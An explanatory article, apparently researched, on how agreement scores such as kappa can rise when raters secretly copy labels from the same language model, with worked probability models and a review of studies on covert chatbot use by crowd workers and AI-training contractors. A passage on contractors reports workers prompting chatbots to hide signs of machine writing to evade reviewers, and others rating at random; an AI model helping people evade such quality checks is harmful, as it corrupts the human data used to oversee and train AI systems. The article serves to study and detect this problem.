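# Why agreement between raters can rise when they secretly rely on the same language model

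## What do agreement scores measure, and what are they taken to show?

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which raters, the people who label a set of items, give the same items the same labels. The items may be newspaper articles, X-rays, online comments or chatbot answers, and the raters may be specialists or workers who take on small paid tasks online. The requester, who commissions the labels, seldom has an answer key, so they compare the raters' labels with one another and treat high agreement as a sign that the labels are good.

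The practice is decades older than language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it rests on the assumption that each rater made their judgments alone. A rater can now paste an item into a language model and submit whatever label it returns. If several raters do this with the same model, they may agree because of the model, and it is no longer clear what their agreement shows.

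Companies often train chatbots toward the answers people prefer by collecting many thousands of choices from raters, who read a question and two answers and pick the better answer. A single choice is hard to interpret because the record shows "answer A" whether the rater compared the answers carefully, skimmed them, or misread the instructions. So the company gives the same pair to a second rater, and often a third. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, explain that the data might come from the quirks of particular people or from properties of the items on which other people could also agree. Repeated labels are supposed to distinguish between these two sources.

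### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. But raters can also agree by guessing. Two raters who choose between two labels by coin toss will agree on about half of the items. Chance agreement is higher when one category is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, consider a set of utterances of which 95% are statements and 5% are requests for information. Raters who label at random in those proportions agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

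Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance would produce, and negative when they do worse. Artstein and Poesio work it through for two raters and 100 utterances:

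| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 = 70 items, so observed agreement is 0.70. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Rater A chooses "statement" 30% of the time and rater B 40%, so if their labels had no connection, they would both choose it on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of items. They would both choose "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the raters' agreement is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect.

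Correcting for chance can change an agreement score a good deal. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether a text was factually consistent with its source. Percent agreement was 60.5%, but kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.07.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

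α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the table above, observed disagreement is 0.30. Two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ about 45.7% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.344, almost the same as kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because its chance level depends on each rater's individual habits. Artstein and Poesio think the objection is overdone, and the dispute matters little here.

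Alpha's practical advantage is that it can handle any number of raters, items that some raters skipped, and scales on which small differences should count less than large ones. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five raters read 40 newspaper articles and rated how strong a political challenger looked, on a scale from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Alpha was 0.76 when a one-step difference counted as a small disagreement, and 0.48 when all differences counted equally.

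No calculation settles how high a score has to be. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as the accepted threshold in their field. A guide for researchers from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2025) notes that values below 0.60 often count as inadequate. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, call anything from 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good, and add that the inventors of one widely copied scale admitted it was "clearly arbitrary". A kappa of 0.62 would fall short of the 0.67 threshold but satisfy the other two standards.

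### Reliability, validity and accuracy

An agreement score directly measures reliability, which is whether the labeling procedure gives the same result when other raters repeat it. A requester who sees a high score would like to conclude that the labels are right, but validity and accuracy are separate properties. Validity is whether the labels measure what they are supposed to measure, and accuracy is how well they match a trusted standard, such as an answer key.

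Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the year of a treaty. Answer A is long, fluent, well laid out and wrong. Answer B is one correct line. Five raters, who neither cheat nor compare notes, all choose A without looking up the treaty. Their agreement is perfect, and five more raters of the same sort would probably choose A as well, so the procedure is reliable. But the choice is inaccurate, as a history book would show. If the requester wanted to measure factual correctness, the labels are also invalid, because they track polish. If whoever wrote the answer key had also fallen for polish, the labels would look accurate but still not measure correctness. Artstein and Poesio similarly note that two witnesses to an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

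Requesters use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy because they can rarely check the accuracy of every label. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, ranks a rater's consistency over time as the weakest evidence, agreement between separate raters as stronger, and a match with a trusted standard as stronger still. But trusted standards are rare, and where one exists for every item, there is no reason to pay for labels. Requesters can therefore use a standard to test little more than a small sample.

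The gap between the two can be large. Nahum and colleagues examined four datasets that researchers use to test AI systems. They had language models flag doubtful labels, and two members of the team then judged the flagged items. They found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in their samples were wrong.

### From agreement to trust

Some further argument has to connect agreement with trustworthy labels. People rarely write it out, but it goes roughly like this:

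1. Several raters labeled the same items separately, with nothing in common but the items and the written instructions.
2. They gave the same labels more often than chance would produce.
3. Something must have led them to the same labels, and the likeliest common cause is the items themselves.
4. So the labels reflect the items, other raters would arrive at them too, and the requester can trust them.

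He, Leng and colleagues (2025) say in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* that consistent agreement suggests raters share an understanding of the guidelines and will keep applying them consistently. They also say that agreement helps determine whether labels are trustworthy.

Step 3 is an argument by elimination, and it relies on step 1 to rule out other explanations. If the raters discussed the items, their conversation would explain the agreement at least as well as the items themselves. *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a set of teaching notes from Third Bit, says the most common mistake in such studies is for two raters to discuss each item, record their labels, and then report high agreement as evidence of reliability. This reasoning is circular because the discussion produced the agreement.

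Agreement between raters is much stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose each rater chooses between two answers and is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, we can multiply their rates, so two raters are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 64/68, or 94%. When three such raters agree, it is 98%. But if one rater copies from another, the two agree on every item and the chance that they are right is still 80%.

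The people who developed these scores explicitly required raters to work independently. In Cohen's 1960 set-up, as Banerjee and colleagues report it, the two raters "operate independently". Hayes and Krippendorff say that no statistic can measure reliability unless different observers "working independently of each other" have repeated the labeling. Krippendorff's guide goes further, forbidding raters to communicate about the task and requiring them to work from identical written instructions "and only these". Krippendorff warns that departures from these rules tend to inflate agreement and lead to mistaken assurances that others could reproduce the data. The guide's examples are recruiting raters who know each other well, training them without documenting it, letting them discuss the instructions, and settling doubtful cases by consensus. Consulting a language model is not among these examples,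 but it plainly breaks the rule about "only these".

In a study by Nahum and colleagues, two expert raters first labeled 222 items separately, without seeing the original labels or the models' labels, and reached a kappa of 0.49. After they discussed their disagreements, kappa rose to 0.85. The discussion was meant to improve the labels and may well have done so, and the team reports both figures. But only the 0.49 is evidence of how closely two other experts would agree if they worked separately.

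The formula for kappa also uses independence, but it doesn't check whether the raters' errors are independent. It calculates chance agreement by multiplying the raters' label frequencies as if their labels had no connection. Real raters should agree more often than this hypothetical baseline because they are looking at the same items. The argument from agreement instead requires conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, knowing that one rater erred doesn't help predict whether another did. Having raters work separately is the usual way to achieve this. Separate work doesn't guarantee conditional independence, as the five raters who admired the polished answer show, but there is little reason to expect it otherwise.

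Calculating kappa doesn't test whether the raters worked independently, because the only inputs are the labels. The table with 20, 20, 10 and 50 in its cells yields a kappa of 0.35 whether the raters worked in different cities or at one desk. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005), an article for physical therapists, lists non-independent ratings, along with prevalence and bias, among the factors that can influence the size of kappa. Nahum and colleagues state in a note to their results that they assumed independence to calculate kappa for their online workers, an assumption many requesters don't disclose. Hayes and Krippendorff mention that zero agreement would suggest raters worked together, because people who disagree on every item have probably coordinated. High agreement doesn't reveal coordination in the same way, because raters who work well independently also agree often.

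### What agreement decides in practice

Requesters can use agreement to judge raters by comparing each rater's labels with those of others on the same items. A rater who is often in the minority may lose pay or access to further tasks. Many requesters also mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know, and drop raters who miss too many.

Agreement also determines which labels enter the dataset. When raters differ, the label chosen by the majority commonly becomes the official one. Nahum and colleagues reviewed their workers' submissions by hand, sent rejected items back to be redone until each had three acceptable labels, and then took the majority label. A low score across the dataset can lead the requester to rewrite the instructions. Low agreement may reflect an ambiguous task or several legitimate readings, and not only careless raters, as He and colleagues point out. Requesters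 tend not to look further after a high score, and academic work often needs one to be published. Hayes and Krippendorff observe that respectable journals typically require numerical evidence of reliability.

Developers also use agreement to estimate the noise in human preference data, which records people's choices between chatbot answers. Suppose two raters pick the same answer on 68% of pairs. If each picks the truly better answer with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, assuming that raters do better than a coin toss. The developer concludes that about one choice in five is a mistake, and that even a perfect judge of answers would match an individual rater only 80% of the time. Developers can use both figures to decide how many raters to hire per pair and how closely to fit the model to their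 choices. If agreement rose to 82%, the formula would put p at 0.9 and halve the estimated error rate, whether the raters had become more careful or had begun to make the same mistakes.

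## How can a shared model raise agreement without raising accuracy?

Raters who take some of their answers from the same language model can agree more often without any change in their individual accuracy. A simple probability model of copying shows how this happens and when it doesn't.

Suppose several raters answer yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to half of them is "yes". On each question, each rater copies the answer of a shared language model with probability c and otherwise judges alone. The raters decide independently of one another when to copy. A rater judging alone is right with probability p, and the shared model is right with probability q, whether the true answer is yes or no. The raters' own errors are independent, and for now the shared model gives all of them the same answer to the same question.

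In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of mixture a "naive strategy". They consider it more common on labeling platforms than subtler schemes, such as combining one's own answer with the language model's by some rule. The copying model also assumes, as they do, that a rater's own errors are conditionally independent of the language model's.

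The copying model is mathematically the same as an older model of majority voting, in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability and otherwise votes on their own judgment. Here, the raters are the voters and the language model is the leader. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, credits one of the earliest versions of the voting model to Boland, Proschan and Tong in 1989.

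### From copying to kappa

Each rater answers "yes" half the time, whether they copy or not, because yes and no are equally common and errors are equally likely on both. Two raters would therefore agree by chance on half the items, so kappa simplifies to κ = 2 × (observed agreement) − 1. We can put accuracy on the same scale by defining h = 2p − 1 for the raters and m = 2q − 1 for the shared model, where 0 means no better than a coin toss and 1 means always right.

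For any two raters and any item, there are three possibilities:

- **Neither rater copies**, with probability (1 − c)². They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is h² on kappa's scale.
- **Only one copies**, with probability 2c(1 − c). They agree if the shared model and the other rater are both right or both wrong, with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). On kappa's scale this is hm.
- **Both copy**, with probability c². They always agree, which is 1 on kappa's scale.

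Weighting each case by its probability gives

κ = c² + 2c(1 − c)hm + (1 − c)²h²

while each rater's accuracy is cq + (1 − c)p, a simple mixture of the model's accuracy and their own.

If the raters and the shared model are equally accurate, with p = q = 0.75, then h and m are both 0.5. If each rater independently copies half of their answers from the model, both copy on 25% of items, only one copies on 50%, and neither copies on 25%. Kappa is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.44, compared with 0.25 without copying.

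| Share of answers copied (c) | Observed agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of each rater | Accuracy of a five-rater majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 0.25 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 0.30 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.44 | 75% | 81% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 0.67 | 75% | 76% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |

Copying doesn't change each rater's accuracy, because a copied answer is as likely to be right as the rater's own. But it makes the majority vote less accurate. Five independent raters produce a correct majority on about 90% of items, because one rater's mistake usually falls on an item that most of the others get right. When raters copy half their answers, their mistakes fall on the same items more often. On the 75% of items where the shared model is right, each rater is right with probability 0.875, and the majority is right 98% of the time. On the other 25%, every copied answer is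 wrong, so each rater's chance of being right drops to 0.375, and the majority is right only 28% of the time. Across all items, the majority is right 81% of the time. When the raters copy everything, the majority always matches the model, so its accuracy falls to 75%.

Kappa would rise from 0.25 to 0.44 while the share of wrong majority labels nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%. A requester who saw the rise in kappa would probably conclude that the raters had improved.

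### Why agreement can fall first

If the shared model is less accurate than the raters, a little copying lowers their agreement. Keep the raters at 75% but suppose the shared model is right only 65% of the time, so that m = 0.3. The formula becomes

κ = 0.25 − 0.2c + 0.95c²

Kappa falls to about 0.24 when the raters copy 10% of their answers from the model, and it rises above its starting value only when they copy more than about 21%. When they copy half (c = 0.5), kappa is 0.39, but each rater's accuracy has fallen from 75% to 70%, and the accuracy of a five-rater majority has fallen from 90% to 74%.

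Agreement dips at first because, when copying is rare, usually only one of the two raters copies on a given item. If each rater copies on 10% of items (c = 0.1), exactly one copies on 18% of items and both copy on just 1%. A rater who copies a weak model agrees with an honest colleague 57.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for two honest colleagues, so a little copying lowers agreement. The share of items on which both copy grows with the square of c, so the agreement added by these items is small at first but eventually outweighs the loss.

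Kappa returns to its starting value when raters copy a share c = 2h(h − m) / (1 − 2hm + h²) of their answers. For skilled raters, this share can be large. Experts who are right 90% of the time start with a kappa of 0.64. If they copy from a model that is right 75% of the time, kappa falls as low as 0.57 and stays below 0.64 until they copy more than 57% of their answers. A requester watching for falling agreement might therefore notice when experts start copying but miss it once copying became common. If the model is at least as accurate as the raters, kappa does not dip, and if the model is more accurate, individual accuracy rises too.

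The size of the dip also depends on the assumption that raters choose independently which items to copy. They may well copy the same ones, such as the longest or most tedious. If all the raters copied the same half of the items in the original example, kappa would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 instead of 0.44. There would be no dip even with a weak model, because copied answers would never be compared with another rater's own judgment.

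### Two explanations of one kappa

The 75% example is easiest to see in counts. Take 1,600 items and two raters who are each right on 1,200 of them:

| | No copying | Half of answers copied |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 975 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 175 |
| They disagree | 600 | 450 |

Copying turns 150 disagreements into agreements, half of them correct and half wrong. The agreement score rises by the same amount whether the shared answer is right or wrong. The two raters now agree more often, but the chance that they are right when they agree falls from 90% to 85%.

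The correlation between two raters' errors, ρ, measures this tendency to be right and wrong on the same items. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. If both raters are right with probability p, then both are right on a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p) of items and both are wrong on a fraction (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p). Adding the two gives observed agreement. Doubling the sum, subtracting 1, and using the fact that 4p(1 − p) = 1 − h² gives

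κ = h² + (1 − h²)ρ

Here p and h describe the labels the raters submit, including the copied ones. The first term is the kappa that independent raters of this accuracy would get, and the second is the amount added by the actual raters' correlated errors.

Karge works out ρ for the opinion-leader version of the problem. When the leader and the voters are equally accurate, ρ = c², where c is the probability of following the leader. At c = 0.5, ρ is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.44, as before. When their accuracies differ, ρ = c²q(1 − q) / [a(1 − a)], where a is the accuracy of the submitted answers. For the 65% model at c = 0.5, this is 0.27.

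A requester can't work out raters' accuracy from kappa alone, because kappa also depends on how correlated their errors are. A kappa of 0.44 fits raters who copy half their answers from a shared model and are right 75% of the time. It also fits independent raters who are right 83% of the time, since h is then 0.66 and h² is 0.44. A majority of five independent raters would be right on 96% of items, compared with 81% for five of the half-copying raters. Raters who are only 60% accurate would also produce a kappa of 0.44 if their errors had a correlation of 0.41.

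Medical statisticians faced this ambiguity decades ago when they evaluated diagnostic tests without a perfect test for comparison. In *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) use a decomposition from Vacek (1985), in which the chance that two tests both detect a disease is the product of their separate detection rates plus a covariance. This is the same split as p² + ρp(1 − p). They apply it to 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada whom doctors had tested for a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive for 40 people and a blood test for 125. The infection rate would be 25% if the stool examination was perfect and 77% if the blood test was. It is impossible to tell from the counts alone which of these rates, or the infinitely many in between, is correct, even before allowing for errors that the two tests share.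 Dendukuri and Joseph also had to use specialists' prior beliefs about each test.

Shared errors can also make observers look more accurate than they are. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated three or four observers and estimated their error rates from their answers, using a method that assumes independent errors. The method underestimated the error rates of observers whose mistakes were correlated and overestimated those of any independent observers in the same group. Torrance gives the example of clinicians with similar training who misjudge the same borderline patients. Raters who use the same language model have a similar shared influence, so those who work alone could look less accurate than they are.

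Dependent errors matter more in some settings than in others. Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997), in *Effects of Dependent Errors in the Assessment of Diagnostic-Test Performance*, found that assuming independence often produced fairly small biases. The biases could be more serious when the disease was rare and the tests gave many false alarms, as in population screening. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, showed how the covariance between two tests relates to kappa. They also point out that if two tests tend to miss the same sick animals, running both and acting on either positive result catches fewer cases than their separate detection rates would suggest.

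### Why correcting for chance does not help

Kappa's correction for chance does not remove the agreement that copying adds. In the copying model, raters answer "yes" half the time however much they copy, so chance agreement is always 50%. Kappa therefore subtracts the same 50% at every level of copying, which leaves the whole increase in the score. Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem because it equals kappa when the labels are balanced and there are many items.

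*The Meaning of Kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) explains that Cohen's correction assumes the ratings divide into a systematic part, where the labels always match, and a random part, where they match only as often as expected from the overall label rates. In one example, a clinician reads the same 100 ultrasound scans twice. The readings match on 88 scans and kappa is 0.61, which implies systematic answers on 61% of scans and something like guesses on the other 39%. The systematic answers don't have to come from the scans. Answers the clinician remembered from the first reading would also count as systematic, as would labels that two raters copied from the same source.

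### When the copied answers differ

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two raters who ask the same question can receive different answers, especially if they phrase the request differently. Let s be the chance that two queries give the same answer. When both raters copy, their agreement on kappa's scale is then 2s − 1 instead of 1:

κ = (2s − 1)c² + 2c(1 − c)hm + (1 − c)²h²

With p = q = 0.75 and c = 0.5, lowering s from 1 to 0.9 reduces kappa from 0.44 to 0.39. If s were 0.625, kappa would stay at 0.25 however much the raters copied, because two sources that are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, give the same answer on 62.5% of items. So copying from language models raises kappa in this example only to the extent that the models' answers match more often than that.

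The same formula covers raters who use different language models, with s as the chance that two models give the same answer. Using different models doesn't solve the problem, because their errors aren't independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The models were unanimous on 319 questions, and their shared answer was right on 90.9% of these. Unanimous answers from nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

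Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two answers, a task that companies also give to human raters. The models included GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. On a general benchmark, these three had an average accuracy of 92%, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.56. On a set of safety-related comparisons, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. On the general benchmark, a pair of leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as a pair from the same company.

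The difficulty of the questions seems to explain little of why the models err together. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by how weaker models did on the same items, the correlations among the leading models barely changed on the general benchmark and fell only slightly on the safety one.

A correlation of 0.60 between two models that are each right 75% of the time corresponds to s = 0.85. Raters who copied half their answers from such models would have a kappa of about 0.36. So even if every rater used a different model, more than half of the rise in kappa from 0.25 to 0.44 would remain.

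### The effective number of raters

A requester who hires five raters may also want to know how many independent opinions the five amount to. Suppose n raters are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. Their average result then varies by chance as much as the average of a smaller number of independent raters would. That smaller number is

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

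The formula comes from survey research, and Kohli credits it to 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. Pollsters often interview several people from the same neighborhood to save travel. Neighbors tend to resemble one another, so the fifth interview on a street adds less information than a first interview elsewhere.

For five raters who copy half their answers from an equally accurate model, ρ is 0.25 and the effective number is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5. Adding more raters helps very little, since ten are equivalent to 3.1 independent raters and a hundred to 3.9, and the limit is 1/ρ = 4. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly found that a set of dependent numerical estimates carries only as much information as a smaller set of independent ones.

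Kohli's nine language models count as only 2.2 independent ones, so nine raters who each copied everything from a different model would give the requester little more than two independent opinions. Human raters aren't fully independent either. Kohli's corresponding figures for people range from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions. Copying would therefore add to a correlation that already exists among real raters, whereas the copying model assumes they start from ρ = 0.

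Ignoring the correlation between raters' votes makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues had five smaller language models compare preferred answers with rejected ones. They prompted each model in two ways, which produced ten judges, equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. They then drew repeated samples of 100 comparisons from one part of the benchmark. A statistical test that treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each comparison as a single observation. Requesters who pool votes from raters who copy the same model would make the same error.

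Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In the copying model, as a group of half-copying raters grows, its effective number keeps rising toward 4, but the accuracy of its majority peaks at about 81% with five raters, then falls to 75% with a hundred and one. Whenever the shared model is wrong, each rater has only a 37.5% chance of being right, so the majority of a large group is almost always wrong too. This is an instance of Boland, Proschan and Tong's result, described in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), that one very influential source can cap a group's accuracy, however large the group.

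The cap disappears if the raters copy fewer than a third of their answers. Even when the shared model is wrong, each rater is then more likely right than wrong, because (1 − c) × 0.75 is above one half, and a large enough group would outvote the model's mistakes. Karge's general condition for large groups gives the same threshold in this case.

The pattern of copying matters as well as the amount. Suppose all five raters copy the shared model on the same quarter of the items and judge the rest alone. Each is still right 75% of the time, kappa is still 0.44, ρ is still 0.25 and the effective number is still 2.5. But the majority is now right on 86% of items, compared with 81% when each rater separately copied on half the items. This fits a point Braha and de Aguiar attribute to Kaniovski (2010), that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation together don't determine how often a majority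 is right. A requester who knew both exactly could still misjudge the accuracy of the final labels by five percentage points.

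## Has this been observed among real raters?

Researchers have observed raters secretly using language models and raters agreeing more when they share a model's suggestions, but in separate studies. Researchers who study covert use estimate how many workers take answers from a model without telling the requester, usually against the rules, but they don't measure agreement. In studies of open assistance, the requester shows every rater the same model's suggestions. Researchers can then compare labels made with and without the suggestions, and agreement is generally higher with them.

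To test directly whether covert use raises agreement, researchers would need to know who had secretly used a model and on which items, then compare agreement among those raters with agreement among raters who worked alone. None of the studies described below does this. The claim is therefore an inference. Some people secretly copy from models, and people who see the same model's answers agree more often, so people who secretly copy from the same model probably also agree more often.

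### How many workers secretly use models

An early estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. Human work also mattered for this task, which they had borrowed from an older experiment on how people lose information when they pass a message along.

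Existing detectors couldn't reliably identify model-written summaries. GPTZero, a commercial one, recognized only six of ten that the team had made with ChatGPT, so the team trained a classifier for this one task. The human-written examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the older experiment, which predated ChatGPT, and the machine-written examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced from the workers' instructions. The classifier correctly labeled 99% of examples held back from training, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it.

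The classifier gives each summary a probability of being machine-written. It flagged 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46%) with a cutoff of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cutoff of 98%. The team's widely quoted range of 33–46% therefore reflects only the choice of cutoff. The small sample creates more uncertainty than the cutoff does. The 95% confidence interval is 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and 20% to 45% for the lower one.

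Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded workers' keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier didn't use, and compared these records with its labels at the stricter cutoff. Workers wrote only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers pasted in parts of the abstract and rearranged them. But 13 of the pasted summaries shared almost no long passages with the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of these. The pasted text must have come from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot, although a worker could also have written a summary in a word processor and pasted it in.

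The group then repeated the task with more people on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*). They first gave 161 workers no instructions about language models. An estimated 33% to 35% of these workers used one, depending on which of three counting methods was applied. The second study took place only four to six weeks after the first, so comparing them reveals little about how use changed over time.

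Next, they randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging model use. Some workers were asked not to use a model, others could not copy and paste or saw the abstract only as an image, and some faced both a request and an obstacle. An estimated 27.6% of workers used a model when there were no restrictions, compared with 15.9% of those who were directly asked not to and saw the abstract as an image. Asking workers to summarize "in your own words" had no clear effect.

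Neither asking workers afterward nor looking for signs of model use identified everyone who had used one. The team had strong evidence against 31 workers, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page or an implausibly fast finish, but only 11 of them admitted using a model. Another 31 workers admitted it although the classifier hadn't flagged them and the team had found none of these other signs.

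The same study comes closest to measuring agreement, because it compared how similar the summaries were. Summaries that the classifier flagged as machine-written scored 45.6% on a measure of uniformity, compared with 27.1% for the rest. They also kept more of the abstract's key terms (40% compared with 31%), which the team used as a rough measure of quality.

However, two summaries can share most of their phrases and still disagree on whether a drug worked. The result makes it plausible that labels copied from a model would also resemble one another, but it doesn't show how often they would match.

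It is also hard to apply these estimates to rating tasks. Kappa usually describes choices among a few options, and a click on "answer A" has no writing style for a classifier to recognize. The incentive to use a model may also differ. A chatbot saves little time on an item that takes ten seconds to judge, but a lot when a rater would otherwise have to read two long answers and check their facts. The 2025 paper predicted that workers would soon use models for multiple-choice questions, "if they are not already doing so". The share of raters who do so could be well above or below a third.

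The estimates are also more than three years old. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues already noted that models could read images and that new tools let workers query a model by selecting text on the screen. Images and blocked pasting would be weaker obstacles for a worker with such tools.

### What contractors reported in 2026

More recent, though anecdotal, evidence comes from people paid to train AI systems. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media on contractors who help improve OpenAI's models. On one project, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the chatbot's responses, which is close to the work that produces human preference data.

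Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors doing work for OpenAI. All three said that reviewers, who check other contractors' work, must not use AI. Two said that people had lost their positions for using AI. One said this happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted to using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

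Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to do AI training work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit workers from using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have used one. Its reply included no figures for how many workers break this rule.

Reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and unusually fast work. The first two signs appear only in written work, so a contractor who let a chatbot choose between two answers but wrote the explanation personally might leave no sign except speed. According to one document, automated detectors are unreliable and reviewers should not rely on them.

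HuffPost Greece reported that workers gave similar accounts to the magazine *New Scientist*. One, under the name Alice, said covert use was very widespread and every company she had worked for had clear rules against it. She avoided detection by telling the chatbot to leave out the usual signs of machine writing, and she thought only careless users were caught. Another, Bob, had used AI against the rules before he was promoted to a job that included catching others who did. His employer's software took screenshots at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab.

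A third worker, Carol, feared losing her income over mistakes, so she began by having a model check her work against the guidelines. Later she ran everything through a model. If a rater labels items herself but changes every label the model flags, her final labels always match the model's. Several conscientious raters who did this could produce the same inflated agreement as raters who copied every answer.

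These accounts show that some people who train AI systems secretly use language models despite rules against it, but not how common this is. Journalists mostly hear from people who have something to report, and "tons" in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 20%.

Some other kinds of misconduct lower agreement. Another contractor told Cox that they either chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If some raters copy a model while others click at random, the two effects can partly cancel, so the agreement score can look ordinary even when both kinds of misconduct are widespread.

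Researchers also disagree about how much AI has affected online surveys. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* uses keystroke records from three studies with 928 participants, run on Prolific between May and July 2025. It warns that fluent answers from a model can hide a participant's inattention. Prolific concluded from its own study that chatbots were not yet infiltrating survey data, as Retraction Watch reported in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

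Prolific recruited participants with high approval ratings, who may be less likely than others to break the rules. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, pointed to the company's financial stake in the result. He also said outsiders couldn't verify the study because Prolific had not let them use its detection tool. For comparison, Prolific had several AI systems complete the entire survey, which is different from a person asking a chatbot about a few difficult items. Even if the study is right that few chatbots take surveys, it leaves much covert use unexamined.

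### What happens when raters see the same suggestions

Long before chatbots, requesters used pre-annotation, in which software suggests labels and people correct them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite studies from 2012 and 2014 that used agreement between raters to judge the quality of the corrected labels. They warn that agreement may overstate quality when the same suggestions influence several raters. They also cite Fort and Sagot (2010), who found that errors were more systematic in corrected labels than in labels people produced without help.

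*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect with language models. The published paper reports 350 raters and 7,000 annotations. The detailed results below come from an earlier preprint, which reports 410 raters.

The main experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each excerpt, five raters recruited through Prolific chose any of 20 labels that applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "not wanting to get the virus". Some raters received no suggestions. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. These suggestions appeared as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. Each rater worked under only one condition.

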